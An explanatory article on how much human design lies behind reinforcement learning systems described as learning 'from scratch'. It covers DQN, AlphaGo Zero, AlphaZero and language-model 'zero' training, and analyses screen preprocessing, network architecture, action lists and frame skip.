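# How Much Human Design Lies Behind Reinforcement Learning "From Scratch"

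## What a claim of learning from scratch says, and what the learner is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that play video games and board games as well as the best human players or better, to make simulated bodies walk, and more recently to improve the reasoning of language models. They often describe the results as learned "from scratch", "without human knowledge" or from a blank slate. Many of these programs did learn without any record of a human doing the task, but people still chose what information each program receives, what it can do, what earns reward, when an attempt ends and how the learning proceeds. How much of the result those choices explain varies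 from system to system.

### One Atari game, step by step

Breakout is a game for the Atari 2600 console in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Breakout and six other Atari games.

The learning program is the *agent*. Everything it interacts with is the *environment*, which here consists of an emulator (software that imitates the console) and the code that delivers images and rewards. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, the picture on the screen, and picks an *action* from a fixed list (move left, move right, launch the ball or do nothing). The emulator then advances the game and returns a new picture and a *reward*, which Mnih and colleagues set equal to the change in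 the game score. The reward is positive when a brick breaks, but at most steps the score doesn't change and the reward is zero. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to a stopping point.

The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes is its *policy*. A good policy cannot simply chase the next reward, because the paddle stroke that matters comes well before the brick breaks. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now until the episode ends, with later rewards counting for less:

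$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that a person picks. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the same point counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of a point today, and the agent has practically no reason to prepare for it.

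The network in this system estimates, for each available action, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Researchers write the estimate as $Q(s,a)$, where $s$ is the recent history of screens and $a$ the action. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With some small probability it takes a random one instead, so that it keeps trying things. Training then moves the estimate for an action towards

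$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward that actually came, plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the situation $s'$ that followed. At the start the network's weights are random and its estimates worthless. The estimates for the moments just before a brick breaks tend to improve first, because there the reward itself enters the target, and the improvement spreads backwards from there to the paddle stroke. Consecutive screens resemble each other too closely for stable learning, so the program also keeps a store of past steps and trains on random samples from it.

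Only the weights of the network were learned. People wrote the link to the emulator, the list of actions, the reward, the discount factor, the update rule, the store of past steps, and the layout of the network. Every reinforcement learning system contains *engineer-supplied structure* of this kind, including those described most boldly. A claim of learning from scratch can therefore mean, at most, that nobody supplied certain things, and readers have to check its wording to find out which.

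### The claims in their authors' words

Mnih and colleagues worded their 2013 claim fairly precisely. They said the agent received only the screen images, the reward, a signal marking the end of each episode and a list of available actions. They ruled out game-specific information, hand-designed visual features and access to the emulator's internal state. The phrase "raw pixels" in the abstract is less precise, because code shrank, cropped and greyed each screen before the network received it. The agent beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015 the group published a larger study in *Nature*, covering 49 games. It called the agent DQN, for deep Q-network, and again described the inputs as only the pixels and the score.

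The language became broader with the board game Go. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero. The title excludes human knowledge altogether, while the abstract excludes human data, guidance and "domain knowledge beyond game rules". The exception for rules is a large one, since the program uses them to look ahead before every move. Silver and colleagues were contrasting the program with their earlier AlphaGo, which had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and only afterwards improved through self-play, that is, by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and received only the positions of the stones as input. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

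Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, learned *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate), "given no domain knowledge except the game rules". But the paper also lists five kinds of domain knowledge that the program used, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later objected that AlphaZero's built-in search is itself a good deal of knowledge.

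The word "zero" was later used for language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where "zero" refers to skipping the stage of fine-tuning on worked examples. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

The widest claim comes from Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that has yet to show a system. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found it (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). By April it had raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), the company described its goal as a "superlearner" that would endlessly discover knowledge and skills "without relying on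 human data". It expects this program to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. The same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product".

The wording of the claim varies with the speaker. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the venture capital firm Sequoia, which co-led the investment, Huang and Lin go further than the company: "No pre-training. No imitation." Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, more mildly describes systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data", which a system could do after starting from human data.

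Huang and Lin also describe an agent learning from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". This is an investor's phrase, not Ineffable's, but it implies that somebody designs the world to teach the agent. NVIDIA, which is designing the training infrastructure with Ineffable, likewise writes of models that learn "through simulation and experience", and people design those simulations too. In Kahn's definition of reinforcement learning, the person training the model also establishes the reward it learns to maximise.

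People who share much of Silver's outlook disagree about simulated worlds. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, also to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, an agent trained only in a simulator has learned a simplification of the world made by the simulator's builders, however little human text was used in its training.

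### Five things a claim may deny

These statements deny different things, and a reader who runs them together will misjudge most of them.

The most familiar claim is that the learner was given no *human demonstrations*, records of people doing the task. The argument for leaving them out is that they may limit how well the learner can perform. The AlphaGo Zero paper offers evidence for this. Silver and colleagues compared the self-taught network with one of the same design trained to predict expert moves. The second network predicted those moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Kahn illustrates the argument with the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which helped to win the game although expert commentators took it for a mistake. On this argument, human judges would have marked the move down. The example is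 weaker evidence because the AlphaGo that played the move had itself started from human expert games.

*Hand-made features* are quantities that a person thinks relevant and writes code to compute. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero defeated, evaluated positions using features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. A program that uses no demonstrations can still rely heavily on such features. Meep, an earlier chess program that Silver and colleagues describe in their account of prior work, started from random weights and learned by self-play how much weight to give to features that people had written. It defeated international masters in 13 of 15 games.

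*Knowledge of the rules* separates the Atari agent from the board-game programs. DQN had to learn what the paddle does by moving it. AlphaZero had the exact rules and used them to compute the positions that would follow from a sequence of moves. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, started without the rules, as Kahn notes. The environment still enforced them during play, but MuZero had to learn its own model of the game to plan.

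*Tuning for the domain* means adjusting the method to suit one task. It is easy to overlook because it may leave only a few numbers in the finished system. The designers of AlphaGo Zero tuned its search settings with an automatic optimiser. They also turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't affect the rules of Go. For AlphaZero, they stopped using these symmetries and kept the same settings for all three games, except that they scaled the random noise in the search to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero therefore has a stronger claim than AlphaGo Zero to being a general method, though both papers use the words *tabula rasa*.

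A claim of learning from scratch may also deny *pretraining*, a stage of learning that comes before the reinforcement learning. Kahn explains that in this stage language models take in vast amounts of text and learn to predict which words are likely to follow. For AlphaGo, denying pretraining is the same as denying human demonstrations, because its only pretraining was on expert games. But the developer of a language model can skip the separate demonstration stage and keep the pretraining, and the pretraining text will still contain a great many demonstrations.

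| System | Human demonstrations | Hand-made features | Rules of the task | Tuning for the domain | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | None | None for any particular game | Not supplied | One design for seven games | None |
| Meep | None | Yes | Supplied | Built for chess | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None; stones only | Supplied | Search settings and symmetries of Go | None |
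| AlphaZero | None | None beyond an encoding of the rules | Supplied | Shared settings, except search noise | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No separate stage; many in the pretraining text | None | Picked up largely from text | Prompt and rewards written for reasoning problems | Yes |

### Task specification and solution guidance

DQN looks almost free of human design in this comparison, but its engineers still supplied a reward, a list of actions and a stopping point. Whether such items count against a claim of learning from scratch depends on what they do. Some are *task specification*, which defines the task, and others are *solution guidance*, which makes a good solution easier to find. Nobody can learn chess unless someone has defined the game, so a critic who counts the rules against AlphaZero has to explain what the alternative would be. Guidance can count against the claim, because the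 learner might have managed without it.

AlphaZero's reward is a clear case of specification. A finished game scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, and there is no other reward. Stockfish's material values, by contrast, are clearly guidance. A queen's value of about nine pawns is not part of the rules of chess; players worked it out over centuries, and programmers added it to the program. Stockfish's opening book, a store of good first moves, is guidance for the same reason.

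A rough test of whether an item is part of the task or only guidance is whether changing it would change how a perfect player, with unlimited time to calculate, would play. Such a player would have to play differently if draws counted as wins, so the scoring is part of the task, but would play the same without the table of piece values. The test is imperfect because guidance can alter the task. For example, a bonus for capturing pieces, meant only to help a beginner, can make hunting for captures the best policy.

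The Atari score is harder to classify. It could count as specification, because it is how the game measures success and human players pursue it too. Mnih and colleagues rely on this when they write that their agent learned "just as a human player would". They also point out that the feedback for an action may arrive only after thousands of steps, so the score gives the agent little guidance on individual actions.

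However, game makers designed these scores to guide human players, and the scores help the agent in the same way. Breakout awards points for every brick, and more for bricks higher up the wall. If the only reward came for clearing the wall, an agent that starts with random moves might wait a very long time to receive it. Points for each brick let the agent learn early that hitting the ball is useful. The agent even has a small advantage over human players, who must read the score off the screen. Code written for that particular game extracts each change in score from the console's memory and passes it to the agent as a separate number.

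Stating the task resolves much of the disagreement. If the task is to score as many points as possible, the score specifies it, but if the task is to clear the wall, most of the points are guidance. The answer also depends on the game. In Pong, a player gains a point when the opponent misses the ball and the higher total wins, so the score nearly defines the game. Mnih and colleagues listed the reward among the things their agent received, so the score is consistent with their claim, though it contradicts the popular version in which the agent learned from the screen alone.

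### The order of work

Judging a claim of this kind takes four steps, and the order matters: fix the wording, list what people supplied, test how much each item contributed, and only then word a verdict. A statement by Huang and Lin about AlphaGo Zero makes a convenient exercise. They write that removing human pre-training and learning purely through self-play raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.)

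According to this wording, removing human games caused the whole gain, which is a stronger claim than saying that AlphaGo Zero did well without them.

The older AlphaGo was rated 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185, a difference of 1,446 points. Between the two programs, the designers also replaced two neural networks with one, adopted a newer type of layer, simplified the search and changed the training procedure.

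For the third step, Silver and colleagues provide two comparisons. They trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and found that the newer layers added over 600 Elo points and merging the two networks added around 600 more. They also report on AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but used human data and hand-made features. It reached 4,858, which is 327 points below AlphaGo Zero and more than 1,100 above the older AlphaGo. Neither comparison is perfect, because gains in Elo do not simply add up and Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in its features as well as its data. But both suggest that most of the gain came from the redesign.

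AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without using human games, but its designers supplied the rules, a search procedure and some tuning for Go. It won 89 to 11 against a closely related program that did use human games, which suggests it did not need them. Most of its lead over the 2016 version of AlphaGo probably came from better engineering.

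## What the agent sees and how its network is built

Before an Atari screen reaches the network, code shrinks it, turns it grey and processes it in other ways. DQN's designers wrote this code in 2013 and revised it in 2015, and researchers still use the revised version. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast new edition of the Atari test suite, applies practically the same steps for its pixel-based agents. Some steps only save computation, while others give the agent information that it could not get from the current screen.

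### From the console's screen to the network's input

The emulator produces 60 pictures a second. Each is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with three colour values per pixel, or 100,800 numbers in total.

The program first merges two successive frames. The Atari 2600 could draw only a few moving objects at once, so many games drew some objects on even-numbered frames and the rest on odd-numbered ones. People watching a television saw a flicker, but a program that examines a single frame can miss an object altogether. In every game, the merging code compares the two frames pixel by pixel and keeps the higher value, so a bright object in either frame appears in the result. The 2013 version lacked this step. Its agent looked at every fourth frame, and in Space Invaders the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible to it. Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game, the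 only setting they changed between games.

Next comes the conversion to greyscale. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes an agent for games with rare rewards, gives the usual formula:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Here $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the red, green and blue values of a pixel and $Y$ is its brightness. The step cuts the data to a third, but it can also make two objects that a human player tells apart by colour look the same to the agent. For example, a red of 255 and a green of 130 both have a brightness of about 76.

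The program then shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. An object two pixels wide on the console's screen is now about one pixel wide. The picture is square because the graphics processor code that Mnih and colleagues used in 2013 accepted only square images. They shrank the screen to 110 by 84 and cut out a square that roughly covered the playing area. Later versions squeeze the whole screen into the square.

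Finally, the program gives the network the last four processed pictures together, which researchers call *frame stacking*. This step supplies something that no single picture contains. Suppose that in Pong the current picture shows the ball at column 44 and row 47, counting from the top left corner, and that the agent's paddle slides up and down at column 76. If the ball was at column 40 and row 50 in the previous picture, its velocity per step is

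$$(44-40,\; 47-50) = (4,\,-3)$$

Suppose the ball is now at column 44 and row 47, counting rows from the top, and was at column 40 and row 50 one step earlier. It is moving right and upwards, and will reach the paddle's column in 32/4 = 8 steps, so the paddle should move to row 47 − 8 × 3 = 23. If the ball was previously at column 48 and row 50 instead, its velocity is (−4, −3). It is moving towards the opponent, and the agent has time to wait. The current picture is the same in both cases, so an agent that received only this picture would have indirect clues at best. A stack of recent pictures shows the ball's earlier positions but does not contain its velocity as a number. The network still has to learn to compare the pictures and move the paddle to the right place.

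The stack spans more than four frames of the game because the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, explains that the program discards the first two frames in each group of four and merges the last two, so the network receives information from eight of the last 16 frames, which span about a quarter of a second. Castro also varied the number of stacked and skipped frames for DQN on five games, with five training runs for each setting, and found a large effect on the scores.

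Castro takes this as evidence that the Atari games are *partially observed*, meaning that the current observation does not fully determine the situation. Mnih and colleagues made the same point in 2013. In theory, they defined the agent's situation as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, but in practice they supplied four pictures, which was a human judgement about how much of the past matters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short memory as the method's main limitation.

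When a task requires remembering more than the last quarter of a second, people have to give the agent some other form of memory. For one phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration with very few rewards, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* added a fifth picture, showing the screen at which the agent last received a reward. People chose that moment for the agent to remember. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), the agent has a fixed number of memory slots and learns which old observation to discard. In one test, a maze, the agent sees a colour that indicates where to go later. An ordinary stack must grow with the length of the corridor to retain the colour, whereas the agent with slots can keep that one observation and drop the others. Another option is a recurrent network, which carries a learned memory from one step to the next.

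The standard code contains nothing specific to balls, bricks or ghosts, and the same code is used for dozens of games, which is consistent with the claim that DQN received no game-specific information. But its design does reflect knowledge of how the console draws images and that motion matters in video games.

### One detector for the whole screen

People also chose the structure of the network that receives the stack. DQN is a *convolutional network*, a type that researchers had developed for recognising images. Its first layer in the 2013 version consists of 16 filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, here 8 by 8 for each of the four stacked pictures, and it responds strongly when the patch of screen under it matches a certain pattern. The network applies each filter across the screen in steps of four pixels, using the same 256 weights on 20 × 20 = 400 overlapping patches.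 A second layer of 32 smaller filters detects patterns in the output of the first. A layer of 256 units then combines the results from across the screen, and the last layer gives one estimate of the return for each action.

The design rests on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. If training makes a filter respond to a ball in the top left corner, the filter will also respond to a ball in the bottom right corner, even if none has ever appeared there. An assumption of this kind is an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. (AlphaZero, which receives the board as a stack of image-like planes, has the same bias.)

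The 16 filters have 4,096 weights between them. Without the bias, each of the layer's 6,400 outputs would have a separate weight for every number in the input, or about 180 million weights in total. Such a layer could compute everything that the convolutional one can, but it would have to learn to recognise the ball separately in every part of the screen. The convolutional design is therefore solution guidance, because a perfect player would play the same way without it, but it is guidance of a very general sort.

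The guidance is limited because the network can still tie its behaviour to particular positions. The layer of 256 units has separate weights for every position, and these make up about 98% of the network's weights. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional agent on Atari games, then shifted the picture by trimming some of its empty border. The game itself was unchanged, but without retraining the agent lost 88% of its performance.

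### Writing DQN's assumptions out by hand

DQN's success could come from assumptions like these or from what the network learned within them. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the two in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* by adding DQN's assumptions one at a time to a much simpler learner with no neural network.

Their learner is linear. It has a fixed list of features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0) on the screen, and it estimates the return of an action by adding up the learned weights of the features that are present:

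$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $\theta_i$ is its weight. The learner adjusts the weights but cannot add features, so when a new list of features improves scores with the same training, the improvement is due to the people who wrote the list.

Liang and colleagues started from an existing list of features called Basic. It divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records, for each tile, whether each of the console's 128 colours occurs there. That makes 28,672 features, such as "there is red in this tile". Each feature is tied to one tile, so the agent can't apply what it learns about a red object in one tile to the same object in the next.

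The first assumption they added was that relative position matters more than absolute position. Their new features, called B-PROS (Basic Pairwise Relative Offsets in Space), record whether two colours occur anywhere on the screen at a given distance and direction from each other, for example yellow three tiles below red. They trained an agent with B-PROS on each of 53 games, 24 times for 5,000 episodes each, and compared its scores with those from four earlier feature sets: Basic, a set of colour pairs at fixed places, a set based on detecting objects, and a compressed code for the whole screen. B-PROS had a higher average score than all four in 41 of the games. In Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, the agent lost by 19 points on average with the best earlier set and won by about 5 with B-PROS.

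Liang and colleagues next added a short history. The new features pair a colour on the current screen with a colour on the screen five frames earlier, again by distance and direction. When both colours are the ball's, the feature records the ball's motion, much as in the Pong calculation above. For this test, they trained on the same 49 games as DQN's designers, and for the same 200 million frames. The feature set with history, B-PROST (the T is for time), beat B-PROS in 40 of the games.

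The last addition was better object detection. A large object fills many tiles with the same colour, and the earlier features did not capture that these pixels belong together. Liang and colleagues therefore grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into "blobs" and recorded only the position of each blob's centre, on a finer grid. The resulting feature set, Blob-PROST, beat both predecessors in 29 of the 49 games. The gain was less uniform than the earlier gains. In Asterix, the average score fell by half, perhaps because the code grouped separate objects together.

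| Feature set | Assumption added | Features in total | Average score in Pong | Average score in Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PROS | Relative positions on one screen | 6,885,440 | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| B-PROST | Relative positions across two screens | 20,598,848 | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| Blob-PROST | Blobs instead of single pixels | 114,702,400 | 20.1 | 46.7 |

Very few of the many possible features are present at any moment. A Pong screen can have as few as six blobs. On an ordinary processor, Blob-PROST made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, compared with about five for DQN.

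The two programs' scores were awkward to compare because DQN's designers had reported only one training run per game, using the best weights saved during that run. Liang and colleagues therefore used several rough measures. On average across the games, 41% of Blob-PROST's runs beat DQN's reported score. Its middle run out of 24 beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games, and its best run did so in 32. DQN had reached at least 75% of a human tester's score in 29 games, which was its headline result. Blob-PROST's middle run did this in 20 games and its best run in 34. Liang and colleagues concluded that their program was competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

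A learner that could not form any new features had thus performed almost as well as a deep network. Much of DQN's advantage over earlier linear programs therefore probably came from the general form of its representation, which people had chosen, and less from the features it learned for each game. Liang and colleagues write that the network's structure contains "a considerable amount of domain knowledge".

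The result does not make DQN's learning unnecessary, though. Liang and colleagues designed their features after DQN had succeeded, by studying how it was built, and they tuned the blob detector on a handful of the games. Blob-PROST also contains more human knowledge of Atari graphics than DQN does. Mnih and colleagues had already objected to earlier programs that used separate features for each colour. Many Atari games give each type of object its own colour, so these features come close to labelling the objects, whereas DQN had to find them in greyscale pictures. The two programs were also good at different games. Blob-PROST scored several times as much as DQN in Gravitar and Frostbite, but DQN was ahead by a similar margin in Breakout and Star Gunner. Liang and colleagues suspect that features built from pairs work poorly when a game requires a view of the whole screen, which DQN's later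 layers can provide.

### Reading objects instead of pixels

Some agents don't have to interpret images. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, read the characters' positions and health from the game's programming interface. For Atari games, a toolkit called OCAtari looks up objects in the console's memory and gives the agent a list of their types and coordinates. People worked out, for each game, which parts of the memory hold objects such as the ball or the paddle.

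Such a list also reflects somebody's opinion about what matters. *Frog Soup* (2025) used OCAtari to let language models play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The list gave the type, position and size of the main objects but omitted the boundary between road and river, the five home bases the frog has to reach, the time left and the number of lives. An agent that used pixels would have seen all of these on the screen.

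In experiments by Derstroff and colleagues, exact object positions did not by themselves make the task easier. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score, their pixel-based agent reached 0.69 over 13 Atari games. An agent that processed the objects' screen coordinates with a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) reached only 0.54. The researchers then subtracted the position and velocity of the player's own figure from those of every object, so that the input gave each object's position relative to the player, such as five pixels to the right, instead of its place on the screen. With this change, the same network reached 1.10, and a simpler network rose from 0.62 to 0.77. A few games, including Asterix, account for most of the difference between the two networks' gains.

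This repeats the lesson of B-PROS a decade later with a modern network. Performance can depend heavily on a single line of preprocessing. Derstroff and colleagues chose the reference object by hand for each environment, and they tested the effect of a poor choice in a simulated game of tag. The agent made 22.4 catches per episode when the reference was the player and 0.7 when it was an irrelevant moving object. An agent with ordinary coordinates made 1.8.

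They also applied the method to a simulation of table football and describe the result as the first agent "trained from scratch via self-play" to play the full game. The agent did learn without human games, but it received exact positions, and its designers chose to present everything it saw relative to the ball. An otherwise identical agent with ordinary coordinates, also trained by self-play, scored only 73 of 50,000 goals when the two played each other. The phrase "from scratch" leaves out this solution guidance, which made the difference between a strong player and a very weak one.

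*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on altered Atari games and found that those given object lists as input coped better when the graphics changed. They often still failed when the game's behaviour changed, because they had learned shortcuts that worked only in the original game.

*Marti-5* (2025) describes an agent for Pong and Breakout that received "no access to the emulator's internal variables", but its input was the console's 128 bytes of working memory, where the game keeps its internal variables. The description closely follows the one Mnih and colleagues gave of DQN, and it is true only of an agent that sees the screen. The memory was not necessarily easier to use than a picture, because the agent had no labels for the bytes. The same paper notes that deep learning agents usually do better with screen images, which make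 spatial relations explicit.

### Agents that drop part of the pipeline

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, trace the standard 84 by 84 greyscale picture to the hardware limits of 2013 and argue that later researchers copied it without testing it. They trained agents on 16 games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, using one colour picture at a time instead of a stack. Larger pictures helped most in games with small or distant objects. However, the most common network design gained little from them in the easier of two training settings. That design has a separate set of weights for each position, so the number of weights grows with the picture. A variant that averages each filter's output over the whole screen avoids this, and at its best settings it scored 28% higher than the common design did at its own best.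 Picture size and network design therefore have to be chosen together. The experiments did not include Atari, where the games and the usual agents differ.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, 2026) departs more radically on Atari itself. The group built a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. Their agent receives colour pictures of 128 by 128 pixels without a frame stack. The program instead blends each new picture into a running average of earlier ones, so a moving ball leaves a fading trail. If each new picture contributes one eighth, the ball's latest position appears at 0.125 of its full brightness, the previous one at 0.109 and the one before that at 0.096, so the brighter end of the trail shows which way the ball is going. The blending should also keep flickering objects visible. The agent improved at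 all six games the group tried, with five and a half hours of play per run.

It still relied on a good deal of supplied structure, some of it new. Square markers in the corners of the display let the software find the game screen in the camera picture and straighten it, and two more markers transmitted the reward. The network also received a running average of the agent's recent actions, with separate values for vertical movement, horizontal movement and the fire button, whereas DQN's network had no record of recent actions. Javed and colleagues did not test their agent with an ordinary frame stack, so their results show that an agent can learn these games without one, but not whether the replacement is better.

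## Which actions the agent may take, and how often

Before training begins, somebody has to list the actions the agent can take and decide how often it chooses one. These two decisions largely determine what the agent does at the start, when it acts at random and can learn only from the rewards it happens to reach.

The Atari joystick has nine positions (the centre and eight directions) and one button, which makes 18 combinations. Few games need them all. Breakout uses four, Space Invaders six, Ms. Pac-Man nine and Gravitar all 18. The standard software therefore offers a reduced list for each game. This list leaves out actions that have no effect, according to the current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*.

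A perfect player would play the same with either list of actions, so the shorter one is solution guidance. It tells the agent something about the game that a new player would have to learn by trying the controls. However, Mnih and colleagues named the list among the things DQN received, so it is consistent with their claim.

### The arithmetic of random play

Atari agents rarely decide on every one of the console's 60 frames a second. Under *frame skip*, the program repeats each chosen action for a fixed number of frames, usually four, which leaves 15 decisions a second. *Go-Explore*, a 2019 paper on games with rare rewards, distinguishes "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", on which the agent acts, because published figures can differ by a factor of four. A standard experiment of 200 million game frames contains 50 million decisions and would last 39 days at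 normal speed.

Frame skip saves computation, but it also changes what random play can reach. Suppose that a reward requires the agent to hold one particular action for 16 frames, about a quarter of a second. An agent that picks uniformly from $|A|$ actions and holds each for $k$ frames has to make the same choice $16/k$ times in a row, with probability

$$P = \left(\frac{1}{|A|}\right)^{16/k}$$

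| Actions | Frames per decision | Probability | Average wait at normal game speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 1 in 18¹⁶ (about 10²⁰) | 68 billion years |
| 18 | 4 | 1 in 104,976 | 2 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 23 seconds |

The agent has learned nothing in any of these cases. With the settings in the last row, it makes a long, steady movement in a given direction a few times a minute. The designer's settings produce this movement, though it may look purposeful.

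The calculation exaggerates the benefit of the shorter list in some games, because several of the 18 combinations can have the same effect. Six of them push the joystick to the right. If a game ignores the vertical direction and the button, an agent moves right on a third of its random decisions with the full list, but on only a quarter with a four-action list. With frame skip, the probability of moving right for sixteen frames is 1 in 81 with the full list and 1 in 256 with the short one. Without frame skip, the probability with the full list is 1 in 43 million. Most of the improvement here therefore comes from frame skip. A short list matters more when success depends on one exact combination or when most actions are useless.

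### How long to hold an action

In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) tested how much frame skip matters. They trained agents on six games and let them skip 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions, with five runs for each combination of game and frame skip. They used neuroevolution, which breeds new networks from those that score well, and gave the networks a representation of the objects on the screen.

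The best frame skip varied widely between games. Agents played Pong and Breakout best with no skipping, since the paddle has to meet the ball precisely, and in Breakout a skip of 180 always gave a score of 0. The best skip was 20 for Q\*bert and 60 for Beam Rider and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best agents made one decision every three seconds. The Space Invaders agents reached 1,912 points, compared with 581 for DQN. This overstates their advantage, because Braylan and colleagues counted the best episode so far in each run, while the DQN figure is an average. The comparison between skips does not have this problem. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, a 2016 paper on networks that read the console's memory, also reports that a skip of 30 did about as well as a skip of 8 in Seaquest.

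*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) explains that frame-skipping helps by reducing the number of decisions in a task, although the agent loses some control. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a point 100 frames away is worth 0.78 of an immediate point if the agent acts on every fourth frame, compared with 0.37 if it acts on every frame.

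The *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) from Keen Technologies, the company behind the Physical Atari robot, report that learning at 60 decisions a second went worse even with an adjusted discount factor. Moving left instead of right for one frame hardly changes the return, so the network has to distinguish between almost equal estimates. The notes also say that games like Breakout benefit from acting at 60 decisions a second. Frame skip is therefore solution guidance that alters the task, because a skip that helps the agent learn can also lower the best score it could reach.

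*DriveMLP* (2026) limited how often an agent for simulated driving could choose an action during training, to guide its learning, and then removed the limit. During training, the program held each action for ten simulator steps, so the agent made 15 decisions in a 15-second drive. The trained agent made a new decision at every step, or 150 in the same time.

Long repeats can also lead an agent to a poor kind of success. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, trained agents to fight a scripted opponent in Street Fighter II. An agent that decided every four frames won 74 of 100 test games, and agents that decided every 16 or every 60 frames won all of them. But when Nguyen and colleagues tried the 60-frame agent on 11 characters it had not met in training, it won no games at all against seven of them. They found that agents tended to repeat the same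 few moves, which happened to defeat the training opponent. Random play with long repeats finds such a trick easily. The game software also offered special moves as single actions, although a human player has to enter them as a sequence of inputs. (Some Minecraft agents have ready-made crafting commands of the same sort.)

An environment's name doesn't always reveal these settings, so readers have to look them up. An older documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Atari*, gives all 18 actions and a skip of 5 as the defaults for "v5" environments, but the current page gives the reduced list and a skip of 4. The current defaults also include sticky actions, random repeats that make memorised play harder. Skips can also multiply. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports that its environment already had a skip of 4 and that another layer of code repeated each action four times, so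 every decision lasted 16 frames. With that setting, even a random agent choosing among all 18 actions has a 1 in 18 chance, at each decision, of holding a given action for 16 frames.

### Removing, merging and discretising actions

Modern video games have far more controls than the Atari joystick, and people who train agents on them usually simplify the controls first. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) collects examples from competitions. The first-person shooter Doom has 38 buttons and five continuous controls, such as mouse movement. The winner of one track of a Doom competition cut these to six actions, and the winner of another track cut them to 256. In Obstacle Tower, a platform game with 54 possible combinations of controls, the winning agent used 12 and the runner-up used six.

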